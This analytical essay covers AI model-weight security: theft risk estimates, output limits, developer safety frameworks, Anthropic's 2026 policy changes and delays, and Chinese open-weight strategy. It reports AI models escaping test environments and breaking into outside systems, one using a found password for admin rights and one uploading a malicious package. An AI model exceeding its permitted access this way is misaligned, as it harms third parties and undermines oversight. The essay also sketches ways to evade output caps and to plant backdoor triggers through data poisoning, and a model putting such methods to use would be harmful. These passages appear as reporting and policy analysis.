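Suppose *p* is one in 10,000, an invented figure. If 50 to 100 people have access, the yearly chance of theft is between 0.5% and 1%. If 2,000 to 3,000 have access, it is between 18% and 26%, about what the developer in the running example faces before it buys any protection.

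Much of the disagreement was about the word "access". Karnofsky later explained that they had been thinking of people authorised to access the weights, and did not know why the policy referred instead to systems that process weights. A data-centre technician may have physical access to such a system without being authorised to read the data on it. Karnofsky thought that the standard covered these technicians and that Anthropic was well protected against them. Another participant pointed out that Amazon designs its servers so that none of its staff can read customers' data, and that an outside security firm had found no gaps in the design. Habryka was not persuaded, because attackers with unlimited physical access to a machine have a long record of success.

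Habryka estimated about a 6% chance that one of the three cloud companies would attempt such a theft within a year. Even if every attempt succeeded and wiped out a 12-month lead, the expected loss in the running example would be $144 million a year. Karnofsky thought an attempt unlikely, and Habryka agreed that it would be a scandal on the scale of Volkswagen's cheating on emissions tests. The cloud companies also have strong reasons not to try. Anthropic's position was weaker on its wording, which left outsiders unable to tell whether the exemption covered dozens of people or thousands. Karnofsky promised to argue for a clearer version, and in 2026 Anthropic rewrote the whole policy.

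### Limits on outgoing data

Output limits, the SL4 measure that caps how fast data can leave the machines holding the weights, can ease this trade-off. Researchers can still work with the weights because most of the output they need is small. A chart or a table of test results is far less than a megabyte.

A lower limit gives the developer more time to notice a theft. The last column of the table uses an illustrative 5% chance of discovery for each day of copying.

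| Limit on outgoing data | Time to copy one terabyte | Chance that the thief finishes unnoticed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 gigabit a second | 2.2 hours | Over 99% |
| 10 megabits a second | 9 days | 62% |
| 1 megabit a second | 93 days | Under 1% |

The limit works whether weights are stolen by a hacker, by a dishonest employee, or through a program that an honest employee runs by mistake. A developer with a low limit can therefore safely check fewer programs by hand, which saves research time.

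Anthropic introduced a preliminary limit on how fast data can leave its systems as part of its ASL-3 protections, and called it more experimental than its other new measures. It hopes to lower the limit until even a thief who had broken into much of its network would find it very difficult to copy the weights before being noticed. To set up the limit, Anthropic had to find out where data was leaving its systems, which also helped it detect intruders. The company sees the limit as a step towards keeping weights on fully isolated networks, if that becomes necessary.

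Some research produces too much data to move quickly out of a secure network that limits outbound traffic. Suppose a model has 100 layers, each of which computes 10,000 numbers for every token it reads. If each number takes two bytes, a full record takes up two megabytes per token, or two terabytes for a million tokens. An interpretability researcher would need more than 18 days to move that record out at 10 megabits a second. They can still do the work, but they have to analyse the record inside the network and take out only the conclusions.

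A thief also has ways around the limit. They can store each weight less precisely, which might halve the size of the file with some loss of quality. If they control the equipment that enforces the limit, they may be able to raise it, so the people it restrains should not be able to change it. The limit does not stop someone from carrying a storage drive out of a data centre. It also does not restrict incoming data. Training requires vast amounts of data, and a saboteur could hide harmful examples in it.

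### Why insights are harder to protect

Limits on outgoing data offer almost no protection for algorithmic insights, which can leak through a conversation. Even a thousand-word written description of a new training method would take only a twentieth of a second to send at one megabit per second.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues identified 44 ways to obtain insights, six of which they added specifically for this purpose. These six include drawing information out of an employee in conversation, recruiting former employees, and reading a screen over someone's shoulder. The experts they consulted thought even amateurs could use some of the 44, because those methods depend more on the company's mistakes than on the attacker's skill.

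RAND's remedies restrict people more than machines. The insight levels, ISL1 to ISL5, are meant to stop the same attackers as SL1 to SL5. At ISL1, the extra measures are few and mostly technical. The burden on staff grows from there:

| Level | Examples of restrictions on staff |
|---|---|
| ISL2 | Teams share sensitive research only with colleagues who need it |
| ISL3 | Separate confidentiality agreements for each compartment; no personal devices for research; spot checks |
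| ISL4 | Two people present for access to the most sensitive insights; strict rules on foreign travel; duty to report relationships; screening on the way out |
| ISL5 | No remote work on insights; living quarters on site; nobody works in more than one of the most sensitive compartments |

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect staff to notice the constraints at ISL3, and expect ISL4 and ISL5 to change how the whole organisation works. They single out the ISL5 rule against working in more than one compartment as particularly difficult for AI research. Someone improving a training method may need to know what the data team and the chip specialists have learned. If nobody is allowed to know all three, the company could miss a combination that would have worked.

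The experts also disagreed about physical measures such as soundproofing and shielded rooms. Those from conventional cybersecurity questioned whether these measures were necessary or worth the money, while most of those from the intelligence world thought them essential for defending against states.

Premise 4 is therefore much stronger for insights than for weights. A developer that wants to protect only its weights can move most of its staff to a restricted interface, limit outgoing data, and reserve close review for the few who still have direct access. But leaked insights also make the weights less valuable, because they help followers catch up.

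Anthropic has begun to restrict some information internally. The July 2026 version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* requires it to share its complete risk reports with at least 200 employees. Previously, it had to share them with all staff who held regular clearance. Anthropic attributed the change to its growth and the sensitivity of some of the material.

### AI agents as insiders

AI agents now do much of the employee work that requires access to sensitive systems, so a developer has to count them as insiders too. An agent that writes and runs experiments needs many of the same permissions as a researcher. An outsider might trick the agent into misusing those permissions, or it might misuse them on its own, as OpenAI's models did when they broke into Hugging Face. According to thezvi's *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic's August 2026 risk report covered a case in which unmonitored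 agents had unrestricted access to sensitive resources.

Agents can also leak information by being helpful. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues warn that a coding assistant with broad access to a company's files may reveal one team's secrets to someone on another team. At ISL4, they would ban AI coding assistants that run outside the company's own systems.

Human review takes much more time when agents write the programs. A group of agents could write a thousand programs in a day, and a person spending six minutes on each would need 100 hours to check them. The developer can have another model do the checking, and Anthropic already uses Claude to help review routine code changes. This saves time, but a flaw that makes one copy of a model unsafe may also make another copy overlook the problem. A limit on outgoing data doesn't depend on a reviewer's judgement, and it slows copying of the weights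 equally whether a person or an agent attempts it.

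## What American developers have promised and done

Most large American developers have published a safety framework that describes the abilities that would make a model dangerous and the safeguards the company plans to have in place by the time a model has them. Anthropic published the first in September 2023, and 11 other companies have followed, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* by Williams and Freund. Weight security is one of these safeguards, so the frameworks are the best public guide to how much of it each developer plans to have.

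### What the policies ask for

Anthropic promises to keep at least ASL-3 security for models that reach its thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. That level is meant to stop criminal gangs and corporate spies. Since May 2025, it has not covered theft by employees with lasting access to the systems that process the weights. Anthropic presents RAND's SL4 only as a recommendation for the whole industry.

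OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 has two thresholds, High and Critical. For High models, OpenAI lists kinds of security controls without saying which attackers they should stop. It left the security standard for Critical models to be written later. A model would count as Critical in hacking if it could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help.

OpenAI requires safeguards for Critical models during development, whether or not it plans to release them. *Closing the AI Security Gap* points out that this rule could miss some internal models. OpenAI may never test them against the threshold, or they may be more dangerous than anything it has released but not clearly Critical.

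Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework recommends security levels from RAND's scale. They range from SL2 to SL4, with SL4 for models that can do AI research with hardly any human involvement.

The other four companies published their frameworks in 2025 and wrote less about weights. Microsoft's Frontier Governance Framework calls for protection against most cybercrime groups and insiders once a model poses a high risk, which is close to SL3. xAI's Risk Management Framework states that the company's security can stop a motivated thief who doesn't work for a state. Meta's Frontier AI Framework limits access to models that the company considers too dangerous to release. Amazon's Frontier Model Safety Framework promises security measures for models that pass a critical threshold, but doesn't use RAND's levels.

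| Developer | Security it aims at | Trigger | How firm the promise is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (2026) | ASL-3; SL4 if the industry does the same | Help with chemical or biological weapons | ASL-3 applies whatever rivals do |
| OpenAI (2025) | Its own High standard; Critical standard not yet written | High or Critical ability in a tracked area | OpenAI may lower it if a rival goes without |
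| Google DeepMind (2025) | SL2 to SL4 | Critical abilities, including automated AI research | A recommendation |
| Microsoft (2025) | Roughly SL3, then something stronger | High or critical risk | Voluntary |
| xAI (2025) | Protection against non-state thieves | None; a claim about existing security | Voluntary |
| Meta (2025) | Small teams and protection against theft | High or critical risk | For critical models, as far as is practicable |
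| Amazon (2025) | No level named | Weapons, hacking or automated AI research | Voluntary |

The companies wrote these policies themselves and can rewrite them, although some governments now require developers to publish such policies. Several policies depend on what competitors do. OpenAI's policy allows it to lower its safeguards if another developer releases a similarly dangerous model without comparable protection. OpenAI must first judge that doing so would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm and announce the change, and it must stay more protective than the other developer. Google DeepMind says its adoption of the recommended measures may depend on whether the rest of the field adopts them.

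Such conditions make some sense, because securing a model does little to protect the public if an equally dangerous one is easy to get. They can also produce a deadlock. Suppose two developers would each pay for SL4 if the other did. Neither can see the other's security, so each may assume the other hasn't paid for SL4 and stay at SL3.

Outsiders check little of what American developers have promised or done to protect model weights. A third party reviews once a year whether Anthropic has followed the main procedures in its policy. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) reports that Anthropic has also given evaluators from METR, SecureBio and Accenture "employee-like access" to its models. This lets outsiders see more but also increases the number of people with inside access. No developer appears to have published an independent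 audit that rates its security on RAND's scale.

### Why Anthropic rewrote its policy

In earlier versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic publicly committed not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards, which implied a pause if the safeguards were late. Anthropic expected later models to need protection against theft by states, among other measures.

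Anthropic released Version 3.0 on 24 February 2026. It separates what the company will do regardless of what its rivals do from what the company thinks every frontier developer should do. Anthropic moved SL4 to the second list and dropped the implied promise to pause.

Anthropic gave three reasons. Its tests often could not show whether a model had passed a threshold, which made it hard to persuade others to act. Governments had moved slowly and were prioritizing competitiveness. And although the company had managed ASL-3 alone "at reasonable costs", it thought the stronger safeguards might be impossible without collective action. It considered defining the higher levels so they would be easy to meet, but decided this would defeat the policy's purpose.

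Anthropic supported the third reason with RAND's statement that SL5 was not yet possible. That explains why one company can't promise SL5, but Anthropic moved SL4 to the industry list, and RAND didn't say that about SL4. The case for moving SL4 depends on cost and competition, as we would expect from premises 1 and 4. Williams and Freund report that Anthropic feared falling behind less responsible developers and losing its ability to do safety research.

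Anthropic also argued that its old policy gave it a reason not to declare that a model had reached a higher threshold, because doing so would have triggered very expensive safeguards or even a pause.

Williams and Freund, who work on AI governance, at first disliked the change. They worried that Anthropic had become more likely to deploy models with unacceptable risks, since breaking a public promise to pause would have brought scrutiny and perhaps regulation. They also feared that other companies would use the new version as an excuse to weaken their own policies. They thought Anthropic could have promised more on its own, such as minimum staffing or investment for its safety goals. Such a promise would suit weight security well, because outsiders can check staffing and spending more easily than they can judge whether a network would withstand an attack by a state.

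Williams and Freund became more positive after studying Anthropic's policy in detail. The old commitment had always been conditional, because a footnote allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if a competitor passed a threshold without equivalent ones. Anthropic also kept all its existing protections. The two concluded that an honest account of the constraints was better than a promise the company would not keep.

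Anthropic replaced the dropped commitments with a public roadmap of goals and regular risk reports. The security goals include research into unprecedented levels of protection and a largely automated way of attacking its own systems that finds more flaws than the hundreds of outside hackers in its bug bounty programme. Another goal is to keep a central record of all critical AI development and use AI to search it for suspicious behaviour by employees and by other AI systems. Anthropic will grade its own progress and does not treat the goals as binding. The risk reports, due every three to six months, must describe any gap between the company's actual security and what it recommends for the industry. They need outside review only in narrow circumstances.

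Under the new policy, Anthropic will also make a significant effort to match a competitor's safeguards if it has strong evidence that they work better than its own and the cost is comparable. This could spread good security between developers. But companies keep the details of their security secret, so strong evidence will be rare, and some developer still has to adopt better safeguards before others can match them.

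### Estimates of security and spending

In the May 2025 talk *Security*, Thiergart (2025), a co-leader of the SL5 Task Force, estimated that most frontier developers were just finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3, that a few might have begun on SL4, and that some were much lower. Thiergart called this a personal estimate and noted that no company had stated its level publicly.

Thiergart said in the talk that researchers still sometimes kept weights on their laptops, which points to the lower end of that range. RAND's measures for SL2 include keeping weights only on servers, so a developer that allowed them on laptops had not fully reached SL2.

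*Closing the AI Security Gap*, written about a year later, puts frontier developers at roughly SL3 and notes that Anthropic had begun to use some SL4 measures. By February 2026, the company had adopted binary allowlisting, which lets a machine run only programs approved in advance. Its limit on outgoing data still fell short of SL4 because the network enforced it instead of the hardware. OpenAI may have taken similar steps but has published less about them.

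The two estimates suggest progress of perhaps one level in a year, but both are judgements. A developer can install most of the equipment for SL3 and still lose its weights to a competent criminal group that finds a single weakness it missed.

No developer appears to publish what it spends on protecting weights. The most useful number is still Anthropic's 2025 figure of 5.2% of employees in security and related roles, which cover far more than protecting weights. In November 2026, the company said that it had moved dozens of technical staff to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards in recent months, and was moving more than 100 others, including several senior leaders (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*). It did not say how many would work on protecting weights. The transfers came mainly from the teams that build new models, so Anthropic also gave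 up some research, which a security budget would not show.

Anthropic has ample money for security. It had raised $141 billion by October 2026 and still had $131 billion of it, according to Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. A security programme costing $1 billion a year would use less than 1% of that cash each year. Delays and demands on skilled staff are more likely to limit Anthropic's security work.

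### The incidents of 2026

Anthropic had several lapses in the spring. In March, its content management system exposed information about the unreleased Mythos model, and the company blamed "human error", according to MediaPost's *Anthropic's Legal Wins, IPO, Next-Gen 'Mythos' Leap*. Later that month, the company accidentally published the source code of Claude Code, its programming tool. In April, on the day Anthropic began a limited release of Mythos Preview, unauthorised users reached the model through access the company had given to a contractor. This may be the same incident as the misuse of an access key that Anthropic learned about that month.

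*Closing the AI Security Gap* treats these lapses as signs of a low standard of security, but they are weaker evidence about how well companies protect weights. A company can run a poorly secured website and still keep its weights on well-guarded servers, and no report suggests that anyone copied weights in any of these cases. The April breach is the most relevant because it shows that a company's security depends partly on contractors it doesn't control.

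Over the summer there was a different kind of failure. Johnson reports that models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta escaped from test environments, and that some broke into real systems. Gangwar (2026) reports in *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks* that one of Anthropic's models, Claude Mythos 5, uploaded a malicious package to the public library from which Python programmers download software.

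Anthropic described its own cases in its IPO prospectus. Tests run with an outside partner had stayed connected to the internet by mistake, and four models used the connection to get into other organisations' computers. The unauthorised sessions lasted between 10 and 34 hours, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic files for IPO and discloses delay in AI training* (2026). In one, an early version of a model found a stored password and used it to gain administrator rights. Anthropic found no evidence that the models had deliberately tried to escape human oversight.

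An open connection like that would also help a thief. In ten hours, an uncapped gigabit line could carry four copies of a one-terabyte model. Nothing indicates that the models in these tests could read any weights, but the episode shows how long an unintended path to the internet can stay open.

Anthropic responded by suspending some hacking tests and pausing the reinforcement learning environments it considered riskiest. These steps protect other people's computers from its models but do much less to prevent theft of the models.

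### The delayed training run

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive announced a more expensive step alongside proposals for AI legislation (Amodei, 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*). The company had voluntarily postponed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. It may extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress by then.

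According to a passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), the delay was "primarily" meant to let Anthropic improve the model's alignment and the protection of its weights. Amodei did not say how much of the time each task needed.

The prospectus puts more emphasis on theft. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month* (2026) reports that Anthropic had delayed pretraining a new model for more than a month to strengthen its safeguards against weight theft. Anthropic did not say when this happened or which model it affected, so this may or may not be the delay Amodei announced. If it is, the company gave investors a narrower reason than it gave the public a month later. If there were two delays, Anthropic has twice accepted a delay partly to protect its weights.

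Only one of the other measures is clearly meant to prevent theft. Anthropic is replacing software components from other companies with its own code to make its weights harder to steal, according to *Dario Amodei outlines AI policy suggestions, Anthropic's internal safety efforts* (Deutscher, 2026).

The rest deal mostly with misuse and the models' own behaviour. Anthropic paused the general release of new frontier models until it could improve the filters that detect misuse, and limited its employees' use of one model while it strengthened monitoring. It will also wait 14 days before using a new frontier model for research into stronger ones.

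Postponing training protects weights better than postponing a release would, because someone can steal a finished model while it awaits release. Delaying training gives Anthropic time to improve its defences before the new weights exist.

In the running example, six weeks of lost lead would cost about $280 million. Amodei wrote that American developers are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. With a 12-month lead, the improvement in security would have to cut the yearly chance of theft by about 12 percentage points to offset the delay within a year. With a six-month lead, the required cut would be 23 points, more than the whole 20% risk in the example. The required cut is smaller if the improvement lasts for several years or if Anthropic recovers some of the time. Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, notes that smaller-scale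 research continues and should make up part of the delay, though far from all of it.

A company concerned only with theft by a close follower might therefore have gone ahead with the training. Anthropic's decision makes more sense if the company also expected a benefit from better alignment, or gave some weight to the public loss. Amodei said no security incident or suspicion of one had prompted the decision. If so, Anthropic differed from most of the firms Gordon and colleagues studied, which waited for a major breach before spending more.

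Some readers doubted the delay was real. One commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining other models and would have spent the next weeks on later stages of training anyway. Another replied that an employee would be tempted to expose a public statement on this scale if it were false. Outsiders can't yet check, because Anthropic has not published the schedule it would otherwise have followed.

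Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, called the essay a step in the right direction but argued that making the risks very small would take many years of slower development, far longer than America's lead over China. That argument is mainly about aligning superintelligent AI. Six weeks could help with weight security if the company already knows which improvements it wants and needs time to install them, but it is far too short for the research that SL5 requires.

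A few hours after Amodei's essay, OpenAI reported a similar delay to its next flagship model, according to Deutscher. In February, Anthropic had dropped its implied promise to pause, partly because it feared falling behind competitors. By November it was willing to fall behind somewhat, though no promise required it to.

### What pushes spending up

Protecting closed models has become far more profitable. Anthropic's revenue rose from about $1.2 billion in the first half of 2025 to $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, Radar Digital reports. Mowshowitz gives third-quarter revenue of $16.8 billion and an adjusted operating margin of 11%, which is roughly $620 million in operating profit a month. That is about three times the profit from the lead in the running example.

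Higher profits change the decision less than one might expect, because they also increase what the developer loses when research slows. If the whole $620 million depended on the lead, the programme in the running example would break even at a lead of about 4.5 months, compared with 5.7 months before. However high the profit, the break-even point can't fall below four months, because with a shorter lead the developer would lose more from the 5% slowdown than it gained from the lower chance of theft. Growing revenue therefore does much more to justify security that costs money than security that slows research.

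Investors could encourage or discourage stronger security. Anthropic's shares rose about 7% when the market opened after Amodei's announcement, Nolan reports. This shows that a delay need not frighten shareholders, but it doesn't show that they valued the extra security. Rumours that Anthropic had made a breakthrough in breaking encryption had spread over the same weekend and could also have moved the price. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that safety measures may slow its progress and affect its revenue.

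Anthropic's ordinary shareholders would find it hard to stop such spending. According to the company's *S-1*, its registration document for the share sale, the founders control 50.1% of the votes on most matters through a special share, and a trust with no financial interest in the company generally elects a majority of the directors. The company must also balance its investors' interests against a public purpose. The founders could therefore spend more on security than profit alone would justify.

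Amodei describes another pressure, from recruitment. When candidates join Anthropic because of a responsible practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. Amodei says those companies usually become much more interested in the practice after a few such conversations, and that customers sometimes have a similar effect. This pressure probably works better for visible practices, such as publishing risk reports, than for weight security, because candidates can't inspect a company's network before they accept a job. Rojas notes that many of Anthropic's customers plan around a predictable release schedule, which gives the company a reason to avoid delays.

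Federal agencies that use AI for sensitive work have every reason to want secure suppliers, so the government could strongly influence developers as a customer. But its main dispute with Anthropic was over how the models could be used, which better protection of the weights would not have resolved. In February 2026, President Trump said he had told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. The company had refused to make its models available for every lawful use, which would have included mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The Department of War also designated the company a supply-chain risk, and a divided appeals panel upheld that designation in September, according to *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026).

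A model's hacking ability affects the need for security more directly. *Closing the AI Security Gap* cites a British government assessment that AI capabilities on benchmark tasks are doubling at least every four months, compared with every eight months previously. A model that can break into well-defended networks is worth more to an intelligence service or a criminal gang, so deterring them takes stronger security. Its theft would also do more harm to the public. The developer's own loss would rise less, unless victims or the government held it responsible. Anthropic told investors that even the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident, which suggests the company sees some risk of having to pay for such harm itself.

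The risk of sabotage may give developers a reason to invest in security even when their lead is short. A developer with only a month's lead has little to lose if someone steals a copy of its model, but it could fall behind if someone damaged its next one. Thiergart argues that the temptation to sabotage a competitor grows when the two sides are level and AI has begun to automate AI research. Progress could then be so fast that a developer set back by a few weeks might never recover. An attacker could also corrupt training gradually, so that the developer wasted months on a model that kept falling short.

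## Why Chinese developers have had less reason to guard weights, and what is changing

American developers guard their weights partly because their closed models earn a lot of money. Most leading Chinese developers publish the weights of their best models and earn far less from them. But Chinese developers don't all follow the same strategy, and their government has become more protective of AI technology and the people who build it.

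### What seven developers publish and how they earn money

| Developer | Best model | Income from models | Public evidence about security |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Published | Paid access; installations for public bodies | An exposed database in January 2025; travel limits on staff |
| Alibaba | Published again, after a closed flagship earlier in 2026 | Cloud services; a share of other hosts' revenue | Travel limits on staff |
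| Moonshot | Published | Its own service; agreements with large hosts | Nothing specific |
| Z.ai | Published | Paid access; collaborations | A general promise to protect unreleased weights |
| MiniMax | Published | Paid access | Nothing specific |
| ByteDance | Closed | Its Doubao chatbot and cloud services | An intern's sabotage of a training project in 2024 |
| Tencent | Unclear | Cloud services and apps | Nothing specific |

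ByteDance is the clearest exception to open release. It keeps its Doubao models closed, according to *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (Cheung and Wang, 2026). But *Red Lines* (Remler, 2026) includes ByteDance among the companies that released open-weight systems around the Lunar New Year. The two accounts may refer to different models, because ByteDance has both open and closed ones, according to *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models* (The Straits Times, 2026).

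Alibaba has changed its mind about whether to publish its best models. Cheung and Wang cite Chinese press reports of a dispute inside the company in January 2026 between the technical team, which wanted to publish the weights in full, and managers, who cared more about revenue from paid access. Alibaba then kept the most powerful version of Qwen 3.6 closed. According to Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, it resumed publishing its largest models with Qwen 3.8 and sought a share of the revenue from outside companies that run them. The strong reason Alibaba had to guard its Qwen 3.6 flagship therefore applied much less to Qwen 3.8.

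There is less evidence about MiniMax and Tencent. Remler counts both among the developers that publish weights and sell cheap access, but that doesn't establish whether Tencent publishes its strongest model.

There is almost no public evidence of how these companies protect their weights. None of the seven appears to have said which attackers its security should stop, how many employees can copy a model, or what it spends on protection. Z.ai, then called Zhipu, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. The signatories promised to invest in protecting their unreleased weights against hackers and insiders, but did not specify a level of security. Some Chinese developers publish safety reports with their models, but these mostly cover how the models behave.

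DeepSeek had the best-documented lapse. In January 2025, the security company Wiz found a DeepSeek database that anyone on the internet could open without a password. It held more than a million log entries, including users' chats and secret keys. DeepSeek closed it soon after Wiz reported it. There is no evidence that any weights leaked, and DeepSeek had just published the weights of its best model, R1. The lapse shows poor basic security in one system, and it put DeepSeek's users at risk more than its models.

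In October 2024, ByteDance confirmed that it had dismissed an intern for deliberately interfering with the training of a model. The intern damaged the company's work without needing to steal anything, and publishing the finished model would not have prevented that.

### What a theft would take from them

The security programme in the running example looks like a much worse investment for a smaller company that publishes its models. Suppose a Chinese developer earns $20 million a month from being ahead of its domestic rivals, a tenth of the American developer's figure, and publishes each model two months after finishing it. Cutting the yearly chance of theft by 15 percentage points would be worth $6 million, but the programme would still cost $50 million in staff and equipment, plus $12 million in slower research.

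If the same company kept its models closed and stayed ahead for a year, the programme would be worth $36 million, still far less than its cost. Lower Chinese salaries could make it worthwhile. If the staff and equipment cost $20 million, the total cost would fall to $32 million and the company would gain $4 million by staying closed. If it published its models after two months, it would still lose $26 million.

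Fast followers reduce the value of secrecy in China too. With dozens of domestic developers and a steady supply of open models, a Chinese company can't expect to stay ahead for long.

Premise 4, that restricting employees' access slows research, may apply less in China. When a shortage of chips limits the number of experiments, researchers already have to wait their turn. A security review during that wait does little to slow research as long as the chips stay busy. No Chinese developer has published figures that would show whether this happens.

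### Why the companies publish

Open release brings users to a little-known company. Z.ai's flagship model was closed in 2024, but the company's leaders changed their minds after DeepSeek published R1. In an interview quoted by Cheung and Wang, Z.ai product director Li Zixuan said, "You need to expand the cake first and then take a bite of it." Li said a company could become famous by publishing a model and still earn money from paid access.

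The strategy has brought users. *Beyond DeepSeek* (Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues, 2025), a Stanford University study, reports that Chinese developers accounted for 17.1% of model downloads from Hugging Face in the year to August 2025, slightly more than American developers' 15.8%. In September 2025, 63% of new modified models on the platform were based on Chinese ones. The Takshashila Institution's *Why Is China Giving Away Its AI Models?* (2026) compares the strategy to that of American companies in the early consumer internet, which gave away email and social networks and earned money from users' attention.

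Downloads don't pay for training, and Meinhardt and colleagues are uncertain how profitable the strategy will be. Alibaba can direct users of its free models to its cloud. DeepSeek and Z.ai had no large cloud of their own when the study came out, so they worked with other providers. DeepSeek also reportedly installed its models on public bodies' computers. By March 2025, at least 72 local government agencies in China had adopted local versions.

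Outsiders also improve the models by adapting them to new languages and tasks, and the original developer can learn from the results. Chinese chipmakers can tune their hardware to a model whose weights they have, which helps developers who can't buy enough Nvidia chips. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told investors in May 2026 that it took four Huawei chips to match one from Nvidia.

Because chips are scarce, Chinese developers give up less by publishing their weights. Webster points out that Chinese start-ups struggle to serve their users while training their next models. If a developer has no spare chips, an outside host that runs its model may be serving customers the developer would have had to turn away.

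Foreign customers may also trust a downloaded model more than a Chinese online service, because they can run it without sending their data to China. Li said Z.ai had to be open to enter the American market because "people just don't accept your API" (its paid online access). A closed Chinese model might therefore earn little abroad even if nobody stole or matched it.

The Chinese government has supported open-source AI since at least its 2017 development plan. It also wants ministries, banks and the armed forces to have models they can run offline and that no foreign company can switch off. Cheung and Wang argue that published weights meet this need better than a closed service, even a Chinese one, because the owner of a closed service can still cut users off.

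### A race for reach

In April 2026, Andrew Lohn, a researcher at Georgetown University, told a US congressional commission that the two countries had different goals in AI. American companies want the most capable AI at any cost and hope that it will eventually improve itself, according to *Chinese Acquisition of AI Technology* (Lohn, 2026). Chinese companies want the widest reach, so they offer free models that are good enough for many uses.

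A company competing for wide adoption loses little when people copy its model, because it wants the model to spread, but a company competing on capability can lose its main advantage. If Lohn is right, weak security at a Chinese developer could reflect a sensible business decision.

Chinese companies also seem to care about capability as well as reach, since they have gone to great lengths to distil the most capable American models. Zhou Hongyi, the founder of the Chinese security company 360, has said that China needs its own version of Anthropic's Mythos. The shortage of chips may also explain part of the difference in priorities. Cheung and Wang put the 2025 AI spending of America's four biggest technology companies at $350 billion or more, and that of their Chinese equivalents at under $40 billion. Companies with so much less money for computing may aim for reach because they can't afford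 to lead in capability.

Lohn also described China's motives for stealing American models as mixed. They were limited until recently, but models have begun to offer a real advantage in hacking. Anthropic had not released Mythos to the public, so China could find out what Mythos could do only by stealing it. AI companies also hold lists of thousands of unpatched software flaws, which would be useful to a spy even without the model. Stolen weights or know-how could help Chinese industry and take business from American companies.

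China also has reasons to be wary of American AI. It blocks American AI services and has accepted chip shortages to support its own chipmakers. Lohn thinks the government may fear depending on technology that the United States could cut off in a crisis. It may also fear hidden behaviour in American models. Researchers have shown that as few as 250 training documents can plant a trigger in a model, and leaked Anthropic code contained a routine for poisoning models built to copy the company's product.

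A thief can run stolen weights at home without the risk of being cut off, but may still fear hidden triggers. If that fear halved the value of a $2.4 billion model, a $10 million theft would need about a 0.8% chance of success to break even, up from about 0.4%. The developer would still need extremely good security to deter it. Fear of triggers should matter less to a hacking unit that tests the model on an isolated network than to a ministry that wants to use it every day.

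### State strategy or company strategy?

The House Homeland Security Committee and the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party published a joint report on 20 November 2026 after a seven-month investigation. The committees consider open release a deliberate state strategy to make other countries dependent on Chinese technology. They examined Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, three American companies that used Chinese models for work such as customer assistance and coding, according to *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026).

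The committees note that China's State Council called for an open-source AI ecosystem with "international influence". Researchers at a state academy described a plan to combine cheap exports with strong ties to the Chinese ecosystem. Leading developers are losing a lot of money, but state funds, state-owned shareholders and subsidised computing help keep them in business. The committees argue that the companies have now begun to make money from their models, because some new licences require large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements.

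Meinhardt and colleagues had described a more varied industry eleven months earlier. They counted more than a dozen organisations releasing powerful open models, including start-ups, large technology companies and university laboratories, each with its own way of making money. DeepSeek seems to have had little or no direct state support before it became famous. In general, the state had helped more by training engineers and building computing infrastructure than by subsidising open-weight developers directly.

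The companies' decisions fit the Stanford account better. ByteDance has kept its best models closed without any known punishment. Baidu, another large Chinese developer, was one of the loudest defenders of closed models until competition from open ones led it to publish its Ernie 4.5 models in June 2025. Alibaba's managers and engineers argued about revenue. If Beijing were directing these releases, its instructions would have to be loose enough to allow all of this. The committees have better evidence that the government supports open release and hopes to gain influence from it than that it directs the releases. State support may also have grown since the Stanford study.

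Their warning about dependence applies more to future models than to published ones. A company that has downloaded a model can keep using it even if Beijing blocks the next version. But it may have built its products around that family of models, and switching takes time and money.

State support could weaken the incentive to protect weights. If a state fund covers part of a developer's losses, the developer bears less of the cost of a theft. Officials would need to care about security themselves to make up for the weaker incentive.

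### Who would steal from a Chinese developer?

No theft of weights from a Chinese developer has been publicly confirmed, so identifying the likely thieves means speculating from what each would gain.

American intelligence agencies have little use for a weaker model's abilities, but they might want to know what an unreleased Chinese model can do, just as China might want to know about Mythos. The agencies might also want models that Chinese customers have trained further on military or government data. Those copies could be worth stealing from the customer even when anyone can download the original model.

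An intelligence agency could gain more by altering a model than by copying it. If the agency planted a hidden trigger in the weights before publication, Chinese ministries and banks might install the altered model on their own offline systems. There is no evidence that this has happened.

Domestic rivals would gain most from stealing a closed model such as ByteDance's Doubao, provided they had enough chips to run it for customers. But hiring a ByteDance researcher might be easier and would also help with later models. Rivals have almost no reason to steal a model from Moonshot or DeepSeek, because they can wait for the company to release the weights.

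Criminals could threaten to publish a closed model unless its owner paid. The same threat would not work against a company that was about to publish the model itself. A gang that broke into an open-weight developer would do better to steal customer data or login keys, or to use the developer's chips.

American companies can learn from Chinese models without stealing anything. China's commerce ministry said in September that some American companies had disclosed distilling large numbers of Chinese models, according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026). This is a weak parallel to the Chinese distillation campaigns where the Chinese model's licence permits distillation, as DeepSeek's licence for R1 does.

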